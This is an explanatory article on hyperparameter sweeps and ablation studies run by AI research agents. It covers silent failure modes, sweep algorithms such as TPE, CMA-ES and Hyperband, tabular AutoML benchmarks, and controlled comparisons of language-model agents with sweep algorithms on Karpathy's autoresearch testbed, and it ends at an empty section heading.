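# Hyperparameter sweeps and ablation studies run autonomously by AI research agents

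## What sweeps and ablations are, and how they can fail without warning

A hyperparameter sweep is a set of training runs that varies the settings of a machine-learning model, either to find good values or to map their effect. An ablation study is a set of runs that removes or replaces parts of a method to measure what each part contributes. Both are routine in machine-learning research, and much of the work is repetitive. Someone writes a configuration, starts a run, waits, reads the score and starts the next one. AI agents can now do this work for days without a person. These agents are language models that write code, run it, read the results and decide what to do next. Older software called AutoML also picks models and hyperparameters automatically, mostly without a language model, but people usually have to write the training code and specify the options beforehand.

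Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Hyperparameters are the settings chosen before training starts. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes them as configuration variables that control how a learning algorithm behaves, and notes that searching for good values by hand becomes infeasible when there are many hyperparameters.

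### A small example

A team might build a program that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The team starts from BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on labelled sentences. The team must choose values for two hyperparameters. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, which makes the model less likely to memorise its examples. The team also uses data augmentation, adding copies of the training sentences with some words swapped for synonyms.

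The team splits its labelled sentences into three sets. It trains the model on the training set, uses the validation set to choose between runs, and keeps the test set unused until the end, when it scores the final choice. A trial is one run with one configuration, together with its score, and the search space is the set of configurations that the sweep may try. Suppose the search space covers learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001 and weight decay from 0 to 0.1, and the team runs 16 trials. The team then picks the trial with the best validation score and scores that model on the test set. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) describes this procedure as the standard setup. The test score tends to be lower than the validation score, because the winning trial ranked first partly by luck. The difference between the score on the data used for selection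 and the score on fresh data is called the generalization gap. If test sentences are used in training or selection, which is called data leakage, the test score no longer measures performance on fresh data.

For the ablation, the team switches augmentation off, trains again and compares the results. The plain classifier is now the baseline, the simpler or existing method that the new one has to beat. An ablation can also replace a part instead of removing it, as *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for automated planning of ablations, states in its instructions to the planning agent. The team might delete random words instead of inserting synonyms, to find out whether synonyms matter or whether any disturbance of the text would work.

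### Which settings to retune

The comparison is fair only if each version of the classifier runs with settings that suit it. *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment, and Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* sets out the scheme in full. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the experiment is meant to measure. The experimenter must tune nuisance hyperparameters separately for each value of the scientific ones. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout, and the conclusions may not hold for other values. In the ablation, augmentation (on or off) is a scientific hyperparameter, the learning rate and weight decay are nuisance hyperparameters, and the batch size (the number of sentences per training step) could be fixed. These roles depend on the question, so if the team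 asked whether weight decay helps at all, its presence would become a scientific hyperparameter and its strength would remain a nuisance one.

A little notation shows what happens when the team skips the retuning. Write V(on, s) for the validation score with augmentation and other settings s, and V(off, s) for the score without it. The fair measure of what augmentation contributes is

best V(on, s) − best V(off, s),

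with a separate search over s on each side. The cheap measure takes s\*, the best settings found with augmentation on, and reuses them:

V(on, s\*) − V(off, s\*).

V(off, s\*) cannot exceed the best V(off, s), so the measure that uses V(off, s\*) either equals the fair one or overstates it. Noise between runs can obscure this, but the bias always favours the component under test.

Interactions between settings can be large. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, trained three kinds of image network with and without weight decay and dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training), at three levels of augmentation. Compared with a model with none of these, weight decay and dropout together raised accuracy by 3.02% on average, light augmentation alone by 8.46%, and all three together by 7.88%. Light augmentation therefore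 added about 8.5 points without weight decay and dropout, but only about 4.9 with them. These figures are rough, because the averages leave out one network for which weight decay and dropout lowered accuracy by 6.22%, and results varied by several points between models. The study also kept the original papers' learning rates, which were presumably chosen with weight decay and dropout in place. That would favour the two techniques, so the finding that they helped less than augmentation is more convincing. *Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* (2018) reports that a higher learning rate worked better once regularization and augmentation were removed.

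Retuning every setting for every comparison is impractical. A grid of four learning rates and four weight decays takes 16 trials for each version of the classifier, and adding four batch sizes raises that to 64. Google advises fixing a setting when the caveat this adds to the conclusions is less of a burden than the extra trials, but warns that learning rates and other optimizer settings interact with most changes and usually need retuning.

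### The decisions in one sweep

Even this small experiment requires a fair number of decisions, and most of them can go wrong without an error message.

| Decision | In the running example | A quiet way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does augmentation improve the classifier? | The question is too broad for one score to answer |
| Metric | Share of sentences with the right label | A high average hides failure on a rare class |
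| Data split | Separate training, validation and test sentences | The same sentence sits in two sets |
| Search space | Ranges for learning rate and weight decay; batch size fixed | The best value lies outside the range |
| Search method and budget | Random search, 16 trials with augmentation and 16 without | One version gets more trials |
| Code | Augmentation routine, training loop, scoring script | The altered sentences never reach the model |
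| Launch | 32 runs on a few processors | A run loads an old configuration file |
| Stopping | Three passes through the training data | A slow starter ends too early |
| Selection | Best validation score for each version | The script selects on the test set |
| Interpretation | Repeat the winners, test once, report the difference | Noise passes for an effect |

Google's guide has a checklist for interpreting results beyond the top score. If the best trial lies near the edge of the search space, the range was probably too narrow. If many trials diverged or failed to run, the space needs adjusting or the training code has a bug. The guide also recommends looking at the loss curves (the model's error over the course of training) of at least the best few trials, because a single number per trial can hide overfitting.

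"Minimal human direction" is a clear term only if it specifies which of these decisions a person still makes. At one end, the protocol in *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for geospatial AI, calls for a largely uniform search space, caps the search at 16 trials per dataset, allows selection on validation data only, and requires five repeats of the best configuration for the test score. An agent that follows such rules carries out a plan in which people have already made most of the decisions that could go wrong. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes giving the agent much more freedom. The researcher brings an idea, goals, metrics and constraints, and the agent plans, implements, runs and analyses experiments for hours to days, with periodic review. Minimal direction in the strict sense goes slightly further. A person supplies the question, the metric, the data and a compute budget, and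 the agent makes every other decision, including what the results mean.

Published scales of autonomy are coarser than this. Nine core contributors to *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, rated on a five-level scale how far agents had taken over 11 kinds of work. Experimentation was rated level four, at which the AI plans, runs and iterates within objectives that humans set, while designing architectures and learning algorithms was rated level two. The scale measures autonomy, not the quality of the output, so a high rating is no evidence that the experiments were sound. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) comes closer to the problem because it separates control of the workflow, execution of tasks and authority to validate results, any of which people can keep. Totals across tasks also hide differences between them, so *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that companies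 report automation task by task.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose an agent runs the whole ablation and reports that augmentation adds 0.6 points of accuracy. What could have gone wrong along the way?

The simplest failure is a crash. For example, a batch is too large for the processor's memory, and the run stops with an error message. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) groups endless hangs with crashes, since a time limit catches them. Agents can read error messages and fix the code, but they may hit the same bug repeatedly. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, studied AIDE, an open-source agent that explores many versions of a program in parallel branches. Only the branch that crashed received the error message. When the researchers gave all branches a shared list of known bugs and fixes, redundant bug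 encounters fell from 46% to 7.8%.

A silent bug makes a run's result wrong, but the run still finishes with plausible numbers. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) defines silent bugs as those that cause no crash, hang or error message. One can easily occur when fine-tuning BERT, because the team must attach a new final layer that outputs "positive" or "negative". If the script creates the optimizer, the routine that updates the weights, before it attaches that layer, the optimizer never updates the new layer. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, lists this bug alongside an ignored attention mask, which would make the classifier read the padding after a short sentence as if it were text. In both cases, the code runs and the loss still falls somewhat.

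For the ablation, a worse bug would be a training loop that calls the augmentation routine but then trains on the original sentences. The runs with and without augmentation would use identical data, the measured effect would be close to zero, and the agent would report that augmentation does not help. Many correctly run experiments also find no effect, so the result would not raise suspicion. Karpathy describes a similar bug in image models in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019). A programmer mirrors the training images but forgets to mirror the labels, and the network still works fairly well because it learns to detect the mirrored images.

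Some of these bugs show up in the logs if the reader knows what the numbers should be. A classifier with two classes should start with a loss near ln 2, about 0.69, and a training loss that rises usually points to a bug. Other bugs leave no visible sign. *TTrace* (2025), which deals with training spread over many processors, warns that a faulty program can produce loss and gradient curves much like those of a correct one. The bug may also be in a library the agent uses rather than in its own code. Tambon and colleagues examined 1,168 closed bug reports for Keras, a widely used programming library, and found 77 silent bugs they could reproduce. One cut a model's accuracy from 100% to 50% when a user saved and reloaded the model. The count includes only bugs that someone noticed and fixed, so it doesn't show how common silent bugs are.

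A misconfigured baseline has poor settings, less tuning than the new method, or broken code, which makes the new method look better than it is. The agent might spend 16 trials on the classifier with augmentation, then run the plain one once with the winner's learning rate. Or it might borrow from another project a schedule for lowering the learning rate; Karpathy cautions that such a schedule can take the rate to zero too early. Each run is healthy by itself, and no single log records that one method got 16 trials and the other got one. Someone has to compare the two sets of runs to check whether they got equal treatment.

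A lucky seed is even harder to notice. The seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial weights of the new layer and the order of the training sentences. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 225 times on a public set of film-review sentences, changing only the seeds. The standard deviation of the validation score, one measure of seed noise, was 0.28 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so if the scores follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.6 points or more in roughly one comparison in eight. A gap of 0.6 points is five of the set's 873 validation sentences.

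Results vary less between seeds for film reviews than for three smaller datasets, where the standard deviation ran from 6 to 10 points, partly because some runs collapsed to guessing the most common label. The best runs on two of these datasets beat published validation scores for the same model by about 7 points. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, used five seeds per task with the newer model RoBERTa-large and found an even wider range, from 0.07 points on a large set of question pairs to 18.22 on a small set that tests whether one sentence implies another. (They label the figure a variance, but their formula gives a standard deviation.) The log of a single run may record its seed, but only repeated runs show how much results vary between seeds. The sweep also has its own seed, and Google points out that a second search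 of the same space may settle on different hyperparameters.

An automated check, a test by software or by another model that flags an invalid experiment without a person reading it, can easily catch crashes. The other failures use up the budget without any visible error, and the sweep goes on to pick a winner from bad numbers. Evidence about autonomous sweeps and ablations therefore has to show both whether the agent searches well and whether its results are valid. An agent searches well if it reaches good configurations without wasting its budget. Au and colleagues found that agents often stopped before tuning hyperparameters, even with much of their compute left. Results are valid if a reported difference would still appear with correct code, an equally tuned baseline and fresh seeds.

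## What AutoML does without human direction

A sweep algorithm repeatedly chooses a configuration, runs a script that trains the model and returns a score, and uses the scores so far to choose what to run next. Sweep algorithms differ mainly in how they choose configurations and how long each run trains.

### Choosing the next configuration

In grid search, the experimenter lists a few values for each hyperparameter and the program tries every combination, so five hyperparameters with four values each take 1,024 trials.

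Random search draws each configuration at random from the same ranges. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed why this usually works better than grid search. On most datasets only a few hyperparameters matter much, but which ones matter varies between datasets. If only the learning rate matters for the film-review classifier, a grid of four learning rates and four weight decays tests only four useful settings in 16 trials, whereas random search tests 16. In the paper's experiments, random search matched or beat an earlier study's grid search on neural networks with a small fraction of the computing time. It did less well against a careful mix of manual and grid search over 32 hyperparameters, performing equally well on four datasets, better on one and worse on two.

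The chance that n random trials include at least one from the best 5% of the search space is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This chance is 56% for 16 trials and 95% for 59, regardless of the number of hyperparameters. But if the search space is badly chosen, even its best 5% may be poor.

Random search ignores its own results. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which Bergstra and colleagues introduced in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), uses them as follows:

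1. Run some random trials and rank them by validation loss.
2. Put the best fraction γ in a "good" group and the rest in a "bad" group. Franceschi and colleagues give 15% as an example, which would be 3 trials out of 20.
3. Fit a probability density to each group, l(x) for the good configurations and g(x) for the bad ones. The fitting method, a Parzen estimator, amounts to a smoothed histogram.
4. Run the configuration with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x), add its score to the list and return to step 2.

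If the three best trials all had learning rates near 0.00003 and the other 17 were scattered across the range, the ratio l(x)/g(x) would peak near 0.00003 and the next trial would go there. The ratio is a sensible guide because the probability that configuration x belongs to the good group rises with it. By Bayes' rule, that probability is γl(x) / (γl(x) + (1 − γ)g(x)).

"Tree-structured" refers to settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) gives the example of a dropout rate for a network's third layer, which does not apply if the network has only two layers. According to *Auto-WEKA* (2012), the original TPE fits a separate one-dimensional density for each hyperparameter. It can therefore miss a pair of values that work well only together.

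CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) can represent such pairs. It samples a batch of configurations from a bell-shaped distribution N(m, σ²C) and updates the distribution after each batch. The mean m is the current best guess, the step size σ sets how widely the samples spread around it, and the covariance matrix C sets the shape of the spread. If high learning rates work well only with high weight decay, C becomes a tilted ellipse, and later samples tend to have high values for both or low values for both.

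After each batch, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the best configurations and stretches C along the directions in which they lay. It also keeps a running record p of the mean's recent moves, called an evolution path. *EvoGrad* (2025) gives the rule for the step size:

σ ← σ · exp[(c/d)(‖p‖/E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)]

Here c and d are constants, and E‖N(0, I)‖ is the length p would have on average if the moves were random. Several moves in the same direction make p longer than that, so σ grows and the search speeds up. Moves that cancel out make p shorter, so σ shrinks and the search narrows. Because CMA-ES samples real numbers, it suits learning rates better than choices such as which optimizer to use.

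### Stopping weak runs early

Successive halving saves computing time by dropping weak configurations early. Despite its name, it often keeps a third instead of half. In the table, the algorithm starts with 81 configurations and trains each for one unit, which might be one pass through the data. After each round, it keeps the best third and triples the training per configuration.

| Round | Configurations | Units each | Units in the round |
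|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The five rounds use 405 units. Training all 81 configurations fully would use 81 × 81 = 6,561 units, about 16 times as much. The 405 figure assumes that every round restarts training from scratch; resuming runs from saved weights reduces it to 297.

The saving depends on early scores predicting late ones. Suppose a configuration with a low learning rate reaches 62% accuracy after one unit, when the 27th-best configuration has 70%. The algorithm discards it, although with 81 units it might have reached 94% and beaten the eventual winner's 92%. The results can't reveal this because the longer run never takes place. According to *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016), an early comparison of two configurations that would end with losses ν₁ and ν₂ is sure to rank them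 correctly only once each loss is within half the gap, (ν₂ − ν₁)/2, of its final value. Configurations that learn slowly or would finish close together therefore need more training before the algorithm can safely drop one.

This error is also biased against configurations that start slowly. Runs with low learning rates tend to do so, and runs with heavy augmentation may too, since the model has more varied sentences to learn from. A sweep that pools versions with and without augmentation could discard most of the augmented ones in the first round, and its result would then look like evidence that augmentation does not help.

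Li and colleagues' Hyperband algorithm runs successive halving several times, with different numbers of configurations and starting budgets, to reduce the risk of dropping configurations that improve slowly at first. The paper's worked example allows each configuration a maximum of 81 units and has five such runs, called brackets. They start with 81 configurations at 1 unit, 27 at 3, 9 at 9, 6 at 27 and 5 at 81. (The paper's own formula gives 34, 15 and 8 for the middle three brackets.) The last bracket is random search with no early stopping, so a slow-starting configuration drawn there gets its full training. But each bracket draws new configurations, so Hyperband never returns to one it has dropped.

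In a test on a small image network, the second most aggressive bracket did best on average, and Hyperband came close to it without anyone having to know in advance which bracket was best. Across three larger image tasks, Li and colleagues found Hyperband more than 20 times as fast as random search. On one of the three, methods that learn from earlier trials were competitive with Hyperband, and one that also stopped runs early did better. The likely reason is that Hyperband still picks its configurations at random, as *DEHB* (2021) points out. The paper also notes that Hyperband is guaranteed to be at most a constant factor slower than random search.

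### Full AutoML systems on tabular data

A full AutoML system chooses the type of model as well as its settings. Auto-WEKA was an early example. Auto-sklearn, which Feurer and colleagues published in 2015, searched over 15 classifiers, 14 ways of preparing features and 4 ways of preparing data, with 110 hyperparameters in all. It started from settings that had worked on similar datasets, and at the end it combined several good models. AutoGluon, a widely used current system, relies less on search and instead trains a fixed portfolio of strong models and combines their predictions (ensembling).

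The older standard test of such systems is the AutoML Benchmark. According to *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), it gives each system one or four hours per task, divides the data into ten folds that take turns as the test set, and enforces the time limit from outside. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a newer benchmark with stricter rules about data. They examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. Only 15 of the AutoML Benchmark's 104 datasets met their criteria.

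For most of its 16 models, TabArena tries the default configuration and 200 random ones, and scores each with eight-fold cross-validation on the training data. It repeats this on 9 or 30 train-test splits per dataset. It then ranks the models by Elo rating, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%.

*TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, September 2026) includes TabArena ratings that show what tuning adds. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, and RealMLP is a neural network.

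| Model | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1178 | 1362 | 1404 |
| XGBoost | 1203 | 1329 | 1352 |
| CatBoost | 1355 | 1382 | 1394 |
| RealMLP | 1217 | 1401 | 1474 |

Tuning raised LightGBM's rating by 184 points, which corresponds to beating its default version about 74% of the time. CatBoost gained only 27 points, well within the margin of error, presumably because its defaults were already good. The value of a sweep therefore depends heavily on how good the defaults are. Tuning also increased LightGBM's median training time from 2 to 417 seconds per 1,000 rows. All the tuning was random search, so these ratings don't show how much TPE or Hyperband would have added.

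AutoGluon 1.6, with four hours per task, scored 1737 in its "extreme" setting, far above any single tuned model in the table, but TabPFN-3.5 scored 1866 with no tuning. TabPFN-3.5 is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on many prediction tasks. It uses a new dataset's labelled rows as context to predict the missing labels without further training. Untuned models have only recently overtaken AutoML. In February 2026, *TabICLv2* (2026) reported that an untuned model won 57% of its comparisons with AutoGluon 1.5 but had a worse average rank because it did badly on some datasets. AutoGluon now includes foundation models, so its score doesn't come only from tuning.

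The companies behind these models ran many of the tests themselves, but reports from competitors show the same overall ordering. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) used an October 2026 version of the leaderboard with 97 single-model entries. All three of NVIDIA's untuned models scored more than 300 points above the best tuned and ensembled trees and networks. The largest NVIDIA model stayed first when the ranking included AutoML systems.

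Sweeps still help on harder data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets. Some have more than 100,000 training rows, and some have test cases from hospitals or countries absent from the training data. On both kinds, conventional models tuned over only 25 random configurations beat the foundation models in the study. Newer foundation models have narrowed the gap, and NVIDIA's largest now leads BeyondArena overall, but Qu and colleagues report that its rankings are still lowest on these two kinds of data.

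### What people supply

Of the ten decisions in the film-review sweep, a sweep algorithm makes about three: which configurations to run, when to stop each run and which trial to select. A full AutoML system also comes with its own model code, search space and internal validation procedure, but people wrote and tested those beforehand. Erickson and colleagues, for example, chose many of TabArena's search spaces in discussion with each model's developers.

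Someone still has to choose the metric and the data split, and the right split can depend on facts that are not in the data. *Beyond IID* illustrates this with two people who use the same record of bank transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators, so she can hold out random transactions as a test set. Bob wants to block fraud as it happens, so he has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A random split would make Bob's model look better than it is. An AutoML system given only the table cannot determine which of these splits is appropriate.

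A wrong split can also change which model ranks first. *Beyond IID* tried random splits on two datasets that needed grouped ones, and the resulting rankings matched the proper rankings only moderately, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.60 (1 would mean identical rankings). It also tried using agents to help select and check datasets, with limited success, and people verified every result.

AutoML also assumes that the code is correct. Orcetra, a small AutoML engine by Zhang and Zhao, appeared to win on 57.1% of 513 datasets, against 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML. But its search loop picked models by their test scores, and it checked the time only between runs, so it took a median of 120 seconds despite a 60-second limit. Zhang and Zhao fixed both faults and repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets, where Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Choosing models by test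 score accounted for about 5 percentage points of the drop, and unequal computing time for most of the rest. The original lead was highly statistically significant because both faults consistently biased the results in the same direction. The faults were visible in the code and timing logs, but not in the table of scores.

### Why a score cannot reveal a silent bug

Sweep algorithms receive very little information. For Hyperband, the user supplies a function that takes a configuration and an amount of training and returns a validation loss. *New methods for old problems* (2022), a physics paper that uses CMA-ES, points out that it also needs only the score. The algorithms are therefore easy to apply to almost any problem, but they cannot detect a silent bug.

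Suppose buggy code returns the loss b(x) for configuration x, where correct code would return f(x). The optimizer receives only values of b. Suppose also that another project has correct code, and its true losses equal b(x) everywhere. Given the same random seed, the optimizer would run the same trials in the same order and pick the same configuration in both projects. No rule based on the scores alone can tell the two projects apart, so a better search algorithm would find the minimum of b faster but would not detect the bug.

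The result depends on the bug. Suppose the film-review script mistakenly divides every learning rate by ten, so that b(x) = f(x/10), and the best true rate is 0.00002. The sweep will select a nominal rate of 0.0002, which cancels the error. The model will perform as well as it should, but the reported learning rate will be ten times too high and will mislead anyone who uses it with correct code. If the search space ends at 0.0001, as in the earlier example, the sweep will select a rate near that limit and the model will be worse than it should be.

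Other bugs lead the sweep towards bad settings. If some validation sentences also appear in the training set, memorising them improves the score, so the sweep will tend to choose too little weight decay. The earlier bug keeps augmented sentences from reaching the model, so the scores differ only by seed noise, but the optimizer still selects the configuration with the best score. It outputs only that configuration and its score, without any warning that the experiment is broken.

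A person can sometimes spot the problem by knowing what scores to expect. After running 256 random trials on one image task, Bergstra and Bengio noted that if someone repeated the experiment and the first four trials all scored below 70%, the hyperparameters were probably not to blame. A programmer could automate this check, but its threshold depends on earlier results, which a new method doesn't have. A language-model agent has more information than a sweep algorithm because it can read the training script, logs and loss curves as well as the score.

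## Controlled comparisons of language-model agents and sweep algorithms

In a sweep, access to code and logs is useful only if it leads the agent to better configurations than a sweep algorithm finds on the same computing budget. Researchers can measure this by giving both the same training script, hardware and hours, then comparing their best scores. One detailed comparison uses autoresearch, a small program that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026.

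### The autoresearch testbed

Autoresearch has three main files. One prepares the data and computes the score, and it stays fixed. Another holds plain-language instructions that a person writes for the agent. The third contains a small language model, its optimizer and its training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Edit the training file.
2. Train the model from scratch for five minutes.
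3. Read the validation score.
4. Keep the edit if the score improved; otherwise restore the previous version.

The score is the number of bits the model needs, on average, to encode one byte of text it has not trained on:

bits per byte = total loss on the validation text / (ln 2 × number of bytes in that text)

Lower is better. Counting bytes instead of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) keeps the comparison fair between models that split text differently.

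The five-minute time limit affects which configurations perform best. A larger model may learn more from each passage but gets through less text in that time, so the best size depends on the processor. The agent tunes a separate, much smaller model rather than itself (Fortune, 2026). Karpathy's two-day run did not include a sweep algorithm for comparison, so it could not show whether the agent was any better than one.

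### Nine methods with the same 24 hours

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, March 2026) compares language-model agents with sweep algorithms. The researchers extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training file, which gave the sweep algorithms a fixed search space. These included the model's depth, its batch sizes, several learning rates and the pattern of its attention windows (how far back each layer can look in the text).

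Four of the nine methods were conventional: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with a random forest. Four relied on a language model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict which configurations will do well. The other two were agents. One proposed values for the 14 settings, and the other, as in Karpathy's design, rewrote the training file freely. The ninth method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

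Each method had 24 hours of training time for each of three seeds, enough for 288 full runs per seed. Language-model inference time between trials did not count toward this limit. The main language model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and some methods also ran with stronger models.

| Method | Mean best score, three seeds |
|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |
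| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code freely | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B limited to the 14 settings | 0.9904 |

The agent limited to 14 settings did worse than random search. An agent that used a much stronger model and could edit code freely came within 0.0002 of TPE's result. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that language models work best as a complement to sweep algorithms, not a replacement.

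The agents in this study were simpler than most research agents. They saw the task description, past results and, when they could edit the code freely, the best code so far, but they had no tools and could not look anything up. The study therefore did not test everything an agent could do with the same experiments.

### Out-of-memory failures

Ferreira and colleagues found that, in the fixed search space, avoiding out-of-memory crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of configurations.

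Their results with the smallest language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, complicate this. Both LLAMBO versions found better configurations than the 14-setting agent, scoring 0.9894 and 0.9873 against its 0.9908 (lower is better), even though they ran out of memory on 59% and 64% of trials and the agent on only 16%. Because crashes end quickly, the LLAMBO version that crashed most still completed about 240 runs in 24 hours, compared with about 284 for the agent.

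The agent explored too little. With every numeric hyperparameter rescaled from 0 to 1, its trials had an average standard deviation of 0.037, compared with about 0.29 for uniform random sampling. An agent can easily avoid crashes by making small changes to a working configuration, but it may then never reach a better region of the search space.

The pattern is the same when agents edit code freely. Memory failures fell from 19% of trials with Qwen3.5-0.8B to 12% with the 27B model, 5% with Opus 4.6 and 3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score of 0.9826 was slightly worse than the 27B model's 0.9814 (lower is better). Weaker models can also break the code in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed on 87–94% of its trials, mostly because of ordinary programming errors.

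### How Centaur works

CMA-ES works from scores alone, whereas a language model knows a good deal about typical settings. But Ferreira and colleagues observed that language models struggle to keep track of a search across many trials. Centaur lets CMA-ES do the tracking:

1. CMA-ES proposes a configuration.
2. On about 30% of trials, the language model receives the internal state of CMA-ES: the mean (its current best guess), the step size (how widely it is searching) and the covariance matrix (which settings it varies together).
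3. The language model uses this state to propose a configuration that replaces the one from CMA-ES. On the other 70% of trials, the original proposal stands.
4. The training script runs for five minutes and returns a score, and CMA-ES updates its distribution.

In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 sequences, a total batch of 133,143 tokens and long attention windows in every layer. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, since powers of two suit the hardware, and switched to short windows to save memory. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The modified configuration got the best score so far in that run.

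In that run, the language model chose 88 of the 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements. About 7% of its trials were improvements, compared with nearly 10% of those CMA-ES chose. The language model may instead have helped by steering CMA-ES away from bad regions, since the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 for Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B.

Scores got worse when the language model chose more of the trials. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.9902 (lower is better) when it chose 80% of them, almost the same as when it worked alone. The 0.8B model did best when it chose only 10%, scoring 0.9744 over two seeds. Opus 4.6 scored nearly the same, 0.9739, when it chose 30%, so it is hard to say how much the stronger model contributed.

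### More seeds and newer models

Most of the gaps near the top of the table are too small for three seeds to resolve. Based on the spreads that Ferreira and colleagues later measured with more seeds, the difference between TPE and free code editing has a standard error of about 0.002 with three seeds each, which is ten times the observed difference. The claim that even a 0.8B model lets Centaur beat every conventional method is just as weakly supported, because with the default 30% Centaur scored 0.9766 and TPE scored 0.9768.

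In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues increased the number of seeds to eight for TPE and for Centaur with Opus 4.6, and ran most other combinations with five. They also added two Claude models. TPE now averaged 0.9755, with a standard deviation of 0.0019, and CMA-ES averaged 0.9774.

| Language model | 14 settings only | Free code editing | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9757 ± 0.0029 | 0.9753 ± 0.0032 | 0.9738 ± 0.0013 |
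| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.9752 ± 0.0029 | 0.9790 ± 0.0021 | 0.9764 ± 0.0006 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9764 ± 0.0016 | 0.9800 ± 0.0047 | 0.9780 ± 0.0028 |

The study's clearest result in March was that the agent limited to 14 settings trailed TPE by 0.0136, far more than the noise. That agent ran on Qwen3.5-27B. The first column shows that the agent matched TPE in the same search space when it ran on either Opus model, so the large deficit was a weakness of one model and not of language models in general.

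Centaur's lead has also become less certain. It beat TPE with Opus 4.6, but with Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 its average was worse than TPE's. Ferreira and colleagues compared each combination with TPE seed by seed, and the result for Opus 4.6 had a p-value of 0.055. They call this significant, although it narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, is the lowest p-value among the nine language-model combinations and includes the seeds that first suggested the effect. (With three pairs of runs, their test could not have given a p-value below 0.125, whatever the scores.)

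On this task, the best agents of spring 2026 and TPE were about equally good, and there is at most suggestive evidence that combining them helps. When results are equal, TPE is the natural choice because it costs almost nothing to run. But the comparison used only one small model and one dataset, and the ranking could differ on other tasks.

The results for Opus 4.6 may also not apply to current agents. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ran 18 models, but no sweep algorithm, on the related task of improving a small language model's optimizer. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the benchmark's gap, Opus 5 closed 53.6% and Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7%. Fable 5's run took 8.7 days, against 3.0 for Opus 4.8, so part of the difference may come from time, although Fable 5 was also ahead after the first 24 hours.

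Newer models could have an unfair advantage over TPE in reruns. A model trained after March 2026 may have good autoresearch settings in its training data, while TPE starts each run with no information about them. Ferreira and colleagues removed their detailed trial logs from public view for this reason.

### Small and large trial budgets

Agents look better when there are few trials. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) compared a language model with TPE at adapting neural operators, networks that learn to solve the equations of physics. TPE normally draws its first ten configurations at random, which is half of a 20-trial budget. To compensate, one version of the test gave TPE 25 trials and the language model 20. The language model still had a lower test error in five of six comparisons. TPE's median error was 1.9 times the language model's when adapting the network to a related problem, and 2.5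 times when adapting it to a different kind of equation.

Six comparisons is a small sample, and the validation curves do not show that TPE had finished improving by trial 20. Still, the result is compatible with the autoresearch result. A language model can suggest reasonable learning rates from the start, while TPE needs trials to find them. After 200 or 300 trials, TPE has most of the information it needs, so the language model's head start matters less.

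*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) gives a similar explanation, based on tests of numerical optimization and of tuning code for particular hardware. Language models were very good at using prior knowledge but weak at open-ended search. The paper recommends using them for problems their training covers well, and using a search that adapts to the task for other problems. An agent would probably be the better choice for the film-review classifier, because the team can run only 16 trials per version and many tutorials give settings for it. For a new architecture and 300 trials, TPE or CMA-ES would be safer.

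### How an agent chooses its next experiment

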